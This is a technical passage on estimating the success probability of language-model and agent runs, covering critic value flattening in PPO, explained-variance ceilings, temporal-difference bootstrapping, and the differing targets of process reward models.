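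The theorem does not apply to a neural network trained end to end, because training changes the basis functions. *On the rate of convergence of fully connected very deep neural network* (2019) contains a bound with the same structure, an estimation error that shrinks with n plus twice the best approximation error, but the logarithm of a covering number replaces K. The covering number is the number of functions needed to approximate every function the network could represent. The bound assumes that training finds the function with the lowest squared error on the data, which nobody can guarantee for a large network. It also ignores what a language model learned in pretraining. With billions of parameters and a few thousand runs, the bound would probably be far above 1, so a developer can find out whether there are enough runs only by testing the predictor on new tasks.

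### Why more tokens are not more data

Both bounds assume independent examples, and prefixes from one run are not independent, since they share an outcome. The martingale property gives the strength of the dependence. Let s be an earlier step and t a later one, and let U_s and U_t be the average of V(1 − V) at those steps. The noise in the label at step s is Y − V(h_s), which is the sum of Y − V(h_t) and V(h_t) − V(h_s). These two parts are uncorrelated, so the correlation between the label noise at s and at t is

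√(U_t / U_s)

In the two-module example, the average uncertainty is 0.24 at the start and 0.15 after the first step, so the correlation is √0.625, or 0.79. Between neighbouring tokens, the correlation is usually close to 1. A run cut into 10,000 prefixes gives the model 10,000 inputs but only one sampled outcome. The extra prefixes help the model learn how the value depends on the stage of the run, but they average out very little noise.

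Runs on the same task are also related. In one collection that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, 6,727 runs by 17 models on 134 tasks, about 70% of the variance in outcomes lay between pairs of a model and a task. If a share ρ of the variance lies between groups, r runs from one group are worth

r / (1 + (r − 1)ρ)

independent runs for estimating an average success rate. The collection has about three runs per pair, which are worth 1.25 independent ones. By this measure, the 6,727 runs are worth about 2,800, and even that is too generous, because the 17 models attempted the same 134 tasks. A developer who can afford more runs should therefore spread them over new tasks, unless the aim is to compare good and bad runs of the same task.

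The same dependence can spoil a test. If prefixes of one run end up in both the training and the test data, a flexible predictor can identify the run and reproduce its outcome. Splitting by run does not fully solve this, because a predictor that can identify the task can still use how often it was solved in the training data. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that a probe could identify the software project from the activations, in some cases perfectly. They therefore kept all runs of a task on the same side of the split and computed their confidence intervals by resampling model-task pairs, not single runs.

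### More prefixes or more rollouts

Developers who generate new training data can also sample several rollouts from each prefix, which reduces the noise in its label but leaves less money for other prefixes. Alfonsi and colleagues worked out the best split. Let a new prefix cost 1 and a rollout from it cost c. With n independent prefixes and m rollouts from each, the total cost is n(1 + mc), and for large n the estimation error is approximately

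(a + b/m) / n

Here b measures the noise in the outcomes, which extra rollouts average out. The constant a measures how badly even the best predictor of the chosen form fits the true values. It contributes to the estimation error because the fit depends on which prefixes happen to be in the sample, and only more prefixes help against that. For a fixed budget B, the error is lowest at

m* ≈ √(b / (a·c)) and n* ≈ B / (1 + m*c)

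For the predictor with five intervals, b/a is the average outcome noise divided by the approximation error, 0.197/0.0021, or about 92. If the prefixes end halfway through a run, a rollout is as long as a prefix, so c = 1 and m* is about 10. A budget of 800 half-runs covers either 400 prefixes with one rollout each, for an estimation error of 0.0025, or 72 prefixes with 10 rollouts each, for an error of 0.0015. The approximation error is 0.0021 in both cases. If the prefixes end at 80% of the run, rollouts are shorter (c = 0.25) and m* rises to 19. If they end at 20%, m* is only 5.

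Even the best split can't reduce the estimation error below c/(1 + c) of its value with one rollout per prefix, a limit of one half when c = 1. Alfonsi and colleagues came close to that limit in a numerical test with c = 1. In practice, a and b are unknown, but one can estimate both from a pilot sample by comparing the fit with some number of rollouts per prefix to the fit with twice as many. The formula also implies that a more flexible predictor, which has a smaller a, should get more rollouts per prefix. None of this applies to finished runs that already exist, because their single outcomes take no further compute to obtain.

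### Value flattening

In reinforcement learning, a language model often trains alongside a value model called a critic, which learns from the same finished runs. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, tested whether critics track changes in the expected reward within a single response. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems with PPO, giving a reward of 1 or 0 at the end of each response and using it as the critic's label for every token. To estimate the expected reward independently, they stopped 64 responses at 19 intermediate points each and sampled 128 to 256 continuations from every point. These estimates often jumped from one point to the next, while the critic's scores hardly moved and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. They call this *value flattening*. They also saw it in a simple maze game, where the critic's scores became smoother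 and less accurate as the maze grew.

They offer two explanations. One follows from an identity for the loss on a single response with T tokens, outcome Y, scores v_t and mean score v̄:

(1/T) Σ (v_t − Y)² = (v̄ − Y)² + (1/T) Σ (v_t − v̄)²

The last term is the variance of the scores within the response, so for any given mean, the loss is lowest when all the scores are equal. The other explanation is that neighbouring prefixes are redundant. They differ by one token, have nearly the same internal representations, and cause nearly the same updates. Thousands of these similar updates push the scores of nearby prefixes towards each other.

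Squared error is still lowest at the true value, despite the variance term. In the two-module example, a successful run through the right module has the values 0.6 and 0.9 and an average loss of 0.085. A flat score of 0.75 would reduce that to 0.0625, but the critic would have to know before the first step which module the agent will open. Averaged over all runs, the true values have a loss of 0.195, compared with 0.24 for a constant 0.6. So with enough data, the critic's scores should not end up flat. But in real data each long prefix occurs only once, and the pull towards a flat line within each response is probably harder to overcome.

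Li and colleagues' proposed remedy, SP³O, trains the critic at only three positions per response, after 30%, 60% and 90% of its length, with a fourth at 95% for long responses. This reduced the critic's squared error, measured against sampled values, by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three main positions, so most of the error remained. Training language models with these critics also raised their average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, from 37.6% to 45.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 48.5% to 50.5% for an 8-billion-parameter one.

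It is less clear why the remedy works. Training with 3 to 8 positions beat training with 16 or 64, as expected under both explanations. But three random positions gave an accuracy of 36.6%, slightly below ordinary PPO, although they limit the variance term just as much. Good spacing or reliable coverage of the later part of the response therefore seems to matter more than using few positions. Without the extra position near the end, accuracy was 44.1%, and the rate of repetitive output was 18.3% instead of 1.1%. These critics may also be biased, because choosing positions as fractions of the final length makes the labeled prefixes depend on what happens later, much like the weights in *EarlyEval*.

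Flattening is easy to miss in a monitor. As training went on, the ordinary critic became better at distinguishing successful responses from failed ones, but its scores varied less within each response. A test that only compares whole responses would have shown only the improvement.

### Explained variance and its ceiling

Papers on critics usually report their accuracy as explained variance:

EV = 1 − Var(Y − f) / Var(Y)

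A constant prediction has an explained variance of 0. A value of 1 indicates perfect prediction, according to both *Le Critique* (2026) and *Knowing When to Ask* (2026).

*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well critics predict the outcomes of agents' runs on tau-bench, a simulation of customer service in which the agent talks to a customer and changes records in a database. The researchers built an ordinary critic by training QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, by regression on the outcomes of 1,280 retail runs. On 100 new runs, its explained variance was 0.41 for retail and 0.28 for airline bookings, which were not in its training data. The paper's own critic wrote its assessment in words, which a separate language model converted into a probability. This critic's explained variance was 0.18 for retail and 0.14 for airline bookings before training,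 and 0.33 and 0.26 after. With 100 runs, the standard error of these figures is roughly 0.08, so the gap between 0.41 and 0.33 is weak evidence that the ordinary critic is better.

An explained variance of 0.41 looks like less than half of what is possible, but 1 is not the maximum here. The maximum is the share of the outcome's variance that a perfect forecast from the prefix removes:

EV_max = Var(V) / Var(Y)

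In the two-module example that is 0.375, so a perfect predictor would score lower there than the critic did on tau-bench. The QwQ-32B agents that Hong and colleagues trained had retail success rates from 0.35 to 0.58. If the test runs were in that range, Var(Y) was between 0.23 and 0.25, and the critic left 0.13 to 0.15 of it unexplained. Chance alone would account for that unexplained variance if the true value of every prefix were either 0.17 or 0.83. The explained variance alone cannot distinguish this case from one in which the outcomes were nearly certain and the critic was poor.

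Comparisons between tasks have the same problem. *Knowing When to Ask* reports 0.76 and 0.79 for critics of tool-using models, which may mean that the critics are better or that the outcomes are easier to predict. Late prefixes also usually have a higher ceiling than early ones. Zero, however, means the same thing on every task, and *EVPO* (2026) finds that the sign of the explained variance reliably predicts whether a critic helps or harms training. A predictor can score high and still have a constant error, because adding 0.1 to every prediction does not change Var(Y − f).

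Two rollouts per prefix are enough to estimate the ceiling. Given the prefix, their outcomes Y₁ and Y₂ are independent and have the same mean V, so their covariance across prefixes is Var(V). Dividing it by Var(Y) gives EV_max. In the two-module example, both rollouts succeed with probability 0.45, and subtracting 0.6² gives a covariance of 0.09, which matches Var(V). If the ceiling for the retail runs turned out to be 0.45, the critic with 0.41 would be nearly as good as any predictor could be. If it were 0.9, the critic would explain less than half of the variance that can be predicted from the prefixes.

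## Learning from later predictions instead of final outcomes

Regression on final outcomes gives an early prefix a label that also depends on chance in all the later steps. *Temporal-difference (TD) learning* instead trains the score of each prefix towards the score of the next one. The martingale property justifies this, since the value of a prefix equals the average value of the prefixes that may follow it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that this target is available at every step, while a target based on the outcome requires the whole run. Using one estimate as the target for another is called *bootstrapping*.

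### One-step, n-step and λ-weighted targets

Let v(h_t) be the predictor's current score for the prefix h_t, and suppose that the run ends after T steps with outcome Y. The *one-step target* for h_t is v(h_t+1), or Y if the next step is the last. (The general formula is r + γ·v(h_t+1), where r is the reward for the step and the discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Here the only reward is Y, at the end, and γ is 1.) The *n-step target* is v(h_t+n), or Y if the run ends within n steps. The *λ-weighted target* averages the targets for every n, with weights that shrink by a factor λ per step:

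G_t = (1 − λ) · [v(h_t+1) + λ·v(h_t+2) + … + λ^(T−t−2)·v(h_T−1)] + λ^(T−t−1)·Y

At λ = 0 this is the one-step target, and at λ = 1 only the outcome remains.

Suppose a coding agent's run has four steps and succeeds. The predictor gives it 0.5 at the start, then 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8 after the first three steps.

| Prefix | Current score | One-step target | Two-step target | Target with λ = 0.5 | Final outcome |
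|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.675 | 1 |
| After step 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 1 |
| After step 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After step 3 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the start, the λ-weighted target is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.125 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 1 = 0.675. With one-step targets, only the last prefix learns directly from the success. Earlier scores rise later, once the scores after them have risen. (ComMCS also mixes estimates from neighbouring steps, but it takes them from fresh rollouts, not from the predictor that it is training.)

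PPO also needs an *advantage* for each token, an estimate of how much that token improved the expected outcome. *Generalised advantage estimation* (GAE) takes the λ-weighted target minus the current score, which equals a weighted sum of the later changes in score:

A_t = δ_t + λ·δ_t+1 + λ²·δ_t+2 + …, where δ_t = v(h_t+1) − v(h_t)

The last change uses Y in place of the next score. In the example, step 2 lowers the score from 0.7 to 0.4. The step's advantage is −0.3 at λ = 0, −0.05 at λ = 0.5 and +0.3 at λ = 1, so PPO would discourage the step in the first two cases and encourage it in the third. With λ = 1, PPO can reward a bad step because of a single lucky run, although the advantage averaged over many runs is correct.

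### Where variance falls and bias enters

The noise in a final outcome comes partly from the next step and partly from the steps after it. If the later scores are correct, a one-step target contains only the noise from the next step, which has variance Var(V(h_t+1) | h_t). In the two-module example, this reduces the variance of the target at the start from 0.24 to 0.09.

If the later scores are wrong, their errors move backwards. Let b(h_t+1) be the error in the next score. The average one-step target is then

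E[v(h_t+1) | h_t] = V(h_t) + E[b(h_t+1) | h_t]

Suppose the predictor assigns 0.7 instead of 0.3 to the wrong module. The targets for the start are now 0.9 and 0.7, with a mean of 0.8, although the true value is 0.6. The average of these targets over n runs has a mean squared error of 0.04 + 0.01/n, compared with 0.24/n for the average of final outcomes. Bootstrapping is therefore more accurate only with five runs or fewer.

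Normally the later scores also improve during training, so the bias shrinks. A larger λ speeds this up because it gives the final outcome more weight in the targets for early prefixes. But if all later scores are too high by b, the λ-weighted target is too high by b·(1 − λ^(T−t−1)). With 100 steps to go and λ = 0.95, the target still has more than 99% of that error.

### Why full prefixes gain little by themselves

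The drop in variance from 0.24 to 0.09 assumed that the scores after the first step were correct. If the predictor must learn those scores from the same runs, the gain can vanish. In the two-module example, 100 of the 200 runs went through each module. Averaging the final outcomes gives the start a value of 120/200 = 0.6. TD learning first estimates 0.9 and 0.3 for the two modules and then averages them, which also gives 0.6. The two methods would agree whatever the outcomes of the runs.

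Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, showed when TD learning is more accurate than learning from final outcomes. They compared the two methods for a finite set of states, with a separate estimate for each state. With enough data, the ratio of TD's mean squared error to that of the other method is a weighted average, over later states, of the fraction of runs reaching the later state that came through the state being estimated. When these fractions are small, TD's relative error is lower because many other runs also provide evidence about the later states.

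In their example, a shop tests 100 versions of a web page, all leading to the same checkout page. Suppose 1,000 visitors see each version, 5% of them click through to the checkout, and 10% of those buy. Counting purchases separately for each version gives a purchase rate of 0.5% with a standard error of 0.22 percentage points. TD learning instead multiplies each version's click rate by a purchase rate estimated from all 5,000 visitors to the checkout. That lowers the standard error to 0.07 percentage points and the squared error to about a tenth of its previous value. But if some versions attract clicks from people who rarely buy, the shared purchase rate is wrong for those versions, which biases TD learning.

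A prefix contains the whole history, so every run that reaches it came through the same earlier prefixes. This makes all the shares 1, and TD learning loses its advantage. Cheikhi and Russo make this point about any representation that keeps too much of the past. For language models, TD learning can therefore help only if the predictor treats different prefixes as similar, which also introduces the bias.

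TD learning can improve comparisons between alternative steps more than it improves estimates of a single value. In simulated chains with 5 states per layer and 120 layers, Cheikhi and Russo found that it reduced the squared error about fivefold when estimating one starting state's value, and up to a hundredfold when estimating the difference between two starting states' values. Once runs from both starting states reach a common state, they share the same estimate for everything after it, so any error in that estimate cancels when one value is subtracted from the other.

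### The bound for linear TD(λ)

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved in the 1990s how far bootstrapping can amplify a predictor's limitations. Their predictor is a weighted sum of fixed basis functions. It learns from an endless Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the current one, with a discount factor γ below 1. With suitable step sizes, TD(λ), the algorithm based on λ-weighted targets, converges to a predictor v* with

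‖v* − V‖ ≤ (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) · min_w ‖w − V‖

The norm is the root-mean-square error over states, weighted by how often the chain visits them, and the minimum is the error of the best weighted sum w. For γ = 0.99, the factor is 100 at λ = 0, about 6 at λ = 0.95 and exactly 1 at λ = 1. If the best approximation has a root-mean-square error of 0.046, as the five-interval predictor did, the bounds for these three values of λ are 4.6, 0.27 and 0.046. The first bound is useless for probabilities because they can't differ by more than 1.

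Language-model training usually sets γ to 1, because discounting would change what the score means. With γ = 0.99, a guaranteed success 1,000 tokens away would have a value of only 0.00004. As γ approaches 1, the numerator of the factor approaches 1 − λ while the denominator approaches 0, so the factor grows without limit for any λ below 1. At γ = 0.9999 and λ = 0.95, it is about 500. The actual error may still be small, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. The theorem also doesn't cover neural networks. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy describe a contrived nonlinear predictor for which TD learning diverges, and show that even a linear predictor can diverge if training samples states at different frequencies than the chain visits them.

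An argument for runs of limited length avoids the division by 1 − γ. In *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the prediction for the next k steps learns from the prediction for k − 1 steps, never from itself, so γ = 1 causes no difficulty. Suppose each step of a run has its own predictor, and a developer fits the last one first and works backwards. Let ε be the largest root-mean-square error that any single fit adds, and e_t the total error at step t. Averaging over possible next steps can't increase a root-mean-square error, so

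e_t ≤ ε + e_t+1, and therefore e_t ≤ (T − t) · ε

With 100 steps, one-step targets and ε = 0.01, the error at the start is at most 1, a bound too loose to be useful. With 20-step targets, errors accumulate over only five fits, so the bound falls to 0.05. Final outcomes need one fit, so their bound is 0.01. In practice ε differs between the three cases because longer targets are noisier and require more runs for the same accuracy.

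### What language-model training has found

In 2024, VinePPO replaced the learned critic with values estimated by sampling continuations from intermediate points, and assigned one advantage to all tokens in a segment. This avoids the bias of a critic but requires extra sampling throughout training. According to *Le Critique*, language-model training has since shifted towards methods without a critic, such as GRPO, which compares each response's reward with the average for several responses to the same problem. Some papers from 2026 still keep the critic and try to improve it.

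*Le Critique* sets λ to 1 in its main experiments, both for the critic's targets and for the advantages. This makes the critic's targets unbiased. It also keeps the language model's training signal unbiased even when the critic is poor, because errors in the critic's scores only add noise. With a lower λ, those errors can push training in the wrong direction.

A side experiment suggests that a λ slightly below 1 may be better for the advantages. On Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles, λ = 0.999888 led to clearly higher rewards than λ = 1, averaged over two training runs per setting. In an 8,192-token response, this λ still gives the outcome about 40% of its full weight at the first token. Earlier comparisons, including those in VinePPO and DeepSeek-R1, tested λ = 1 against much lower values. At λ = 0.95, the weight of an outcome 1,000 tokens away is below 10^−22,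 so such tests provide little evidence about values just under 1. The side experiment changed λ only for the advantages, so it doesn't show whether critics should also learn from bootstrapped targets.

*Le Critique* looks for lower variance elsewhere, by giving the critic information z that the language model does not see. The critic then estimates E[Y | h, z], and with the best possible fit its squared error can't be higher than without z. The information must not come from the rest of the response itself, or the training signal would become biased. The experiments trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on three kinds of task:

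- In Reasoning Gym, the critic received the correct answer.
- In CodeIO, where the model predicts the inputs or outputs of programs, it received three other responses to the same problem and their rewards.
- In Sudoku, where the model fills one cell per turn, it received the solved grid.

The informed critic explained more of the variance in rewards than an ordinary one on every task, and the language models trained with it earned higher rewards. The gain was largest in Sudoku, where an ordinary critic almost has to solve the puzzle to judge a half-filled grid. A monitor for new tasks won't have a solution to use, but earlier attempts at the same task could help if someone has checked them. *Le Critique* also tried a weighted average of an ordinary critic's score and the success rate of the other responses, with the weight fitted to predict outcomes. The best weight was usually well away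 from both 0 and 1, so the critic and the success rate each contributed information that the other lacked.

Any method with a low λ depends on changes in the critic's score from one step to the next, and these can be badly wrong. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these changes with changes in success rates from rollouts. In one response, the model moved from a correct equation to a false claim about its only solution. The success rate fell by 0.992, while the critic's score rose by 0.036. In another, a correct counting step raised the success rate by 0.430, but the critic's score fell.

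To see how common this was, Wang and colleagues took five checkpoints from the training of Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics. At each checkpoint the model wrote 8 responses to each of 64 problems, and the researchers sampled 128 continuations from each of nine points in every response. Among intervals where the continuations' success rate changed, the critic's score moved in the same direction 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last. Guessing would give 50%. Sampling noise causes some of the disagreement, since the difference between two success rates near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.06, but it would only pull the figure towards 50%. The failure resembles value flattening, but bootstrapping did not cause it, because these critics had learned from final outcomes with λ = 1.

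The remedy in *TPPO* uses the fact that Bayes' rule turns changes in value into sums of log-odds:

logit V(h_t+1) − logit V(h_t) = ln( P(next token | h_t, success) / P(next token | h_t, failure) )

Here logit V is ln(V / (1 − V)). The same rule works for whole steps. In the two-module example, the odds of success start at 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The agent opens the right module in three quarters of successful runs and one eighth of failed runs, a ratio of 6. Opening it therefore multiplies the odds by 6, to 9, and raises the value from 0.6 to 0.9. The TPPO critic outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far and converts the sum into a probability. It still learns from final outcomes, but each token's number receives a correction from every later position in the response.

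With the language model held fixed, this critic matched the direction of change in 52.7% of intervals, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic with the same loss. For changes larger than one standard error, the figures were 53.9% and 51.1%. The critic improved but remained close to chance on individual intervals. Even so, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 34.6% with PPO to 41.6% with TPPO for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 37.5% to 45.9% for an 8-billion-parameter model. TPPO also beat PPO when the advantages used a λ of 0.95 or 0, although the critic always learned with λ = 1.

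In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) likewise train a critic's scores for every prefix on final outcomes, and only then use the differences between neighbouring scores to judge tokens. This avoids bootstrapping in the critic's targets, but any error in the differences still affects the language model's training.

### When bootstrapping is worth its bias

When responses are short and easy to check automatically, there is little reason to accept the biased targets that bootstrapping produces. Bootstrapping is more useful when finished runs are scarce. An agent may work for hours before anyone can check the result, and TD learning can use the completed part of the run in the meantime. It can also use runs that never produce an outcome, such as the 145 WebShop runs that hit the step limit, by taking the score of the last prefix as the target, provided that enough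 similar runs did finish.

The possible gain is largest for rare outcomes. Suppose a failure requires four events in a row, each with probability 0.1, so that it occurs in one run in 10,000. Estimating this probability with a relative standard error of 10% takes about a million complete runs. Estimating the four probabilities separately and multiplying them gives the same precision with about 3,600 trials of each event, or 14,400 short pieces of runs in total. This works only if the chance of each event does not depend on how the run reached that point.

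Cheng and Weare (2024), in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, prove a general version for undiscounted chains with n states. Under their conditions, the amount of data needed to learn from final outcomes can grow exponentially with n, while the amount needed for TD learning grows at most like n³. In a simulation with 40 states and slow movement between them, targets about 30 steps ahead gave the lowest error, below both one-step targets and final outcomes. But the training data has to cover the intermediate states. When Cheng and Weare sampled starting states as often as the chain naturally visits them, TD's error also grew exponentially, and with 80 states the data usually did not determine an estimate.

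For a coding agent, a useful intermediate state might be the tests that pass, the files changed and the remaining budget. Many runs reach similar states by different routes, so a predictor can combine their evidence about what happens next. If the route still matters, for example because the agent has misunderstood the bug report, combining those runs biases the prediction. A developer can check for this by training predictors with several values of λ and comparing their Brier scores on finished runs of new tasks.

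## Process reward models as predictors of the final answer

PRMs score a solution while it is still being written, so their scores could be used to predict the final answer. However, developers train PRMs for at least four different targets, and a score that is right for one target can be badly wrong for another.

### Four targets with one name

Lightman and colleagues (2023) trained a process reward model (PRM) to predict whether each step is correct. People judged about 800,000 steps of solutions to mathematics problems, and the resulting dataset, PRM800K, became a standard source of training data. PRMs trained on rollouts, such as Math-Shepherd, instead estimate the value of the prefix. Setlur and colleagues (2025) reward *progress*, the change in value caused by a step. *From Correctness to Utility* (Zhou, Cao and Ye, 2026) presents the Prefix Utility Model (PUM), which predicts *gain*,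 the success rate with the prefix minus the success rate without it.

Suppose a model has to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are not divisible by 3, and succeeds 60% of the time when it starts from scratch. The values in this table are invented, but the arithmetic is real.

| Step of the solution | Correct? | Value afterwards | Progress | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Writes the sum as 1 + 2 + 4 + 5 + … + 100 and plans to add term by term | Yes | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
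| 2. Pairs the terms as (1 + 2), (4 + 5), …, (97 + 98) and counts 32 pairs | No | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| 3. Recounts and finds 33 pairs | Yes | 0.8 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| 4. Calculates 33 × 99 + 100 = 3,367 | Yes | 1.0 | +0.2 | +0.4 |

Step 1 is correct but lowers the value, because adding 67 numbers one at a time makes mistakes more likely. Step 2 is wrong, and step 3 repairs it. A PRM for correctness should give step 1 a high score, while a value model should lower its forecast. Many datasets don't label the repair. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, for example, the Qwen team at Alibaba removed every step after the first one labeled incorrect.

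For a single problem and policy, the gain is the value minus a constant, and it is also the sum of the progress so far. Value and gain therefore rank the prefixes of one problem in the same order, but they can rank prefixes from different problems differently. A prefix of value 0.5 has a gain of −0.4 if the model normally solves the problem 90% of the time, and +0.4 if it normally solves it 10% of the time. Deciding whether to continue requires the value, which is 0.5 in both cases.

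According to Zhou and colleagues, Setlur and colleagues measure progress by the best of four attempts. If one success in four is enough, step 1 lowers the chance of success from 0.97 to 0.87, which is half the penalty for a single attempt.

### Which labels predict best

The Qwen team trained PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from three sources: rollouts, a 72-billion-parameter language model acting as judge, and the human labels in PRM800K. One test measured how often the complete solution that the PRM scored highest out of eight had the right answer, averaged over seven benchmarks. The other test, ProcessBench, requires a PRM to identify the first wrong step in a solution or indicate that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on solutions with errors and the accuracy on solutions without errors.

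| Source of labels | Training solutions | Accuracy, best of 8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The PRMs rank in the opposite order on the two tests. The differences on the first are small, though, and a majority vote among the eight answers did slightly better than all three PRMs, at 66.2%. The differences on ProcessBench are much larger, partly because it includes 521 solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. Averaged over ProcessBench's four sets of problems, the PRM trained on human labels found the error in 38% of these solutions, while one trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels found it in 4%.

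A result of 4% is terrible for checking proofs, but it may be the right behavior for predicting the final answer, because these solutions do reach the correct answer. ProcessBench therefore penalizes some good forecasts. Choosing among complete solutions is closer to predicting the outcome, but those solutions already include their final answers. Neither test measures how well a PRM predicts the outcome from half a solution.

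The scores on ProcessBench are dated. In January 2025 the Qwen team's PRMs, trained on labels for which rollouts and a judge gave the same result, reached 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. OpenAI's o1-mini, which is now several generations old, reached 87.9 as a judge. The task is still in use, and *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) describes finding the first error as a widely adopted criterion. But in their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn that accuracy on such benchmarks may not carry over to selection, search or training.

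The target also determines how to combine the scores of several steps. If each score is the probability that one step is correct, given that the earlier steps were, multiplying them gives the probability that all are. Values already take the earlier steps into account, so multiplying them counts those steps more than once. In the example, their product is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.064 for a solution that is certainly right, while the last value alone is 1. Consistent with this, the Qwen team found that the last score worked best for PRMs trained on rollouts, while the product or the minimum worked better for PRMs trained on judged or human labels.

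Zhou and colleagues compared targets in a setting where the PRM has to judge unfinished solutions. In *beam search*, only the partial solutions with the best scores survive to the next round. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, accuracy depended strongly on the PRM and on the number of candidates N:

| Scoring model | N = 4 | N = 20 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM (step labels from Math-Shepherd) | 43.2% | 40.0% | 23.0% |
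| PQM (value-style scores) | 42.8% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| CRM (conditional probabilities, explained below) | 50.2% | 57.8% | 65.6% |
| PUM (gain) | 57.4% | 68.0% | 73.6% |

PQM and PUM learned from the same prefixes, so Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference between them to using gain instead of value. That is doubtful. To train PUM, they let six small models continue each prefix eight times, subtracted each model's success rate without the prefix, and rescaled the results. They then turned them into 280,000 comparisons between two prefixes of the same problem. In such a comparison, the success rate without the prefix cancels:

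[q(h) − q(∅)] − [q(h′) − q(∅)] = q(h) − q(h′)

Here q(h) and q(h′) are a model's success rates from the two prefixes, and q(∅) is its success rate from scratch. PUM therefore learned mostly which prefix had the higher average success rate across six models. Its advantage probably comes from that averaging, from removing pairs on which the six models disagreed, and from learning a ranking instead of noisy numbers. Someone would have to convert PUM's scores into probabilities before using them in a halting rule.

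Zhou and colleagues also confirmed that the continuing policy matters. They trained one version of PUM that gave most weight to the weakest of the small models and another that gave most weight to the strongest. The first was better at choosing among solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, and the second was better at choosing among those by the much stronger Qwen2.5-32B.

### Linking the steps to the answer

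Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), which Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Linking Process to Outcome*, connects steps and answer through a chain of probabilities. Let h(t) be the probability that the solution goes irreparably wrong at step t, given that it has not done so before. The probability that it is still on track after t steps is

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(t))

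If the three steps of a solution have risks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, S falls from 0.9 to 0.72 to 0.36. At the last step, S is the predicted chance that the answer is right. The model learns from complete solutions, each labelled with whether the answer is right and, if it is wrong, where the first error occurs.

CRM's gains in choosing among complete solutions were modest. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote 128 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, CRM's choice was right 56.6% of the time and an ordinary PRM's 54.6%. With eight solutions, the ordinary PRM was ahead 54.2% to 53.0%. Picking a correct solution whenever the 128 included one would have scored 90.2%.

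Zhang and colleagues interpret S(t) as the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. That holds only at the end. Earlier, S(t) leaves out the errors still to come, and the value is

V(h_t) = S(t) · P(no fatal error later | none so far, h_t)

S would be systematically too high as a forecast in the middle of a solution. Before the first step, it is 1 even for a problem that the model solves 60% of the time, and it can only fall from there, whereas the expected change in the value is zero.

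*The Weakest Link Tells It All* needs no labels for steps at all. Its PRM outputs, for each prefix, the probability p_t that the first t steps contain an error. A weighted average turns these into one prediction for the whole solution:

P = Σ w_t · p_t, where w_t = exp(p_t/α) / Σ_j exp(p_j/α)

Training pushes P towards 1 if the final answer is wrong and towards 0 if it is right. P is a weighted average in which prefixes with higher probabilities get more weight. For probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 and α = 0.2, P is 0.87, close to the maximum of 0.9, while a plain average would be 0.4. Using the maximum instead failed in preliminary experiments. The last prefix alone is enough to predict whether the answer is right, so the PRM soon gave meaningful scores only there. With the weighted average, every prefix has some influence on the loss.

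The paper proves that for a sufficiently small α, the loss has a unique minimum, where every prefix gets its true label. The main condition is that an error-free prefix can't be arbitrarily more common in failed solutions than in successful ones. Otherwise the PRM could label a harmless opening as an error because failures often begin that way. The theory also assumes that a solution with a right answer has no wrong steps, but the 521 solutions in ProcessBench contradict this. In tests on finding errors and on choosing among solutions, the method beat earlier PRMs that were also trained only on final answers.

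Ordinary regression on the same data gives an error-free prefix a low score if failure is likely later. The weakest-link method is designed to score that prefix as error-free, which makes it better suited than regression to locating mistakes but less suited to forecasting.

### Scoring in the middle of a step

If a PRM scores only finished steps, the model has to complete every step that the search then throws away. Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, propose that PRMs are also "partial reward models": the score after the first τ tokens of a step predicts the score at its end. In 2024, *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* had made a similar observation about complete responses. Early rejection works like this:

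1. Generate the first τ tokens of the next step for each of N candidates.
2. Score these fragments with the PRM and keep the best N/M.
3. Let the survivors finish the step, then branch each into M new candidates.

Let Δ be the smallest gap in expected partial score between the best candidate and any other, and σ the noise in the scores. Cheshmi and colleagues derive the bound

P(best candidate discarded) ≤ (N − 1) · exp(−Δ² / (4σ²))

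With 16 candidates, the bound is 3% when the gap is five times the noise, but it rises above 100% when the gap is three times the noise, so it no longer guarantees anything.

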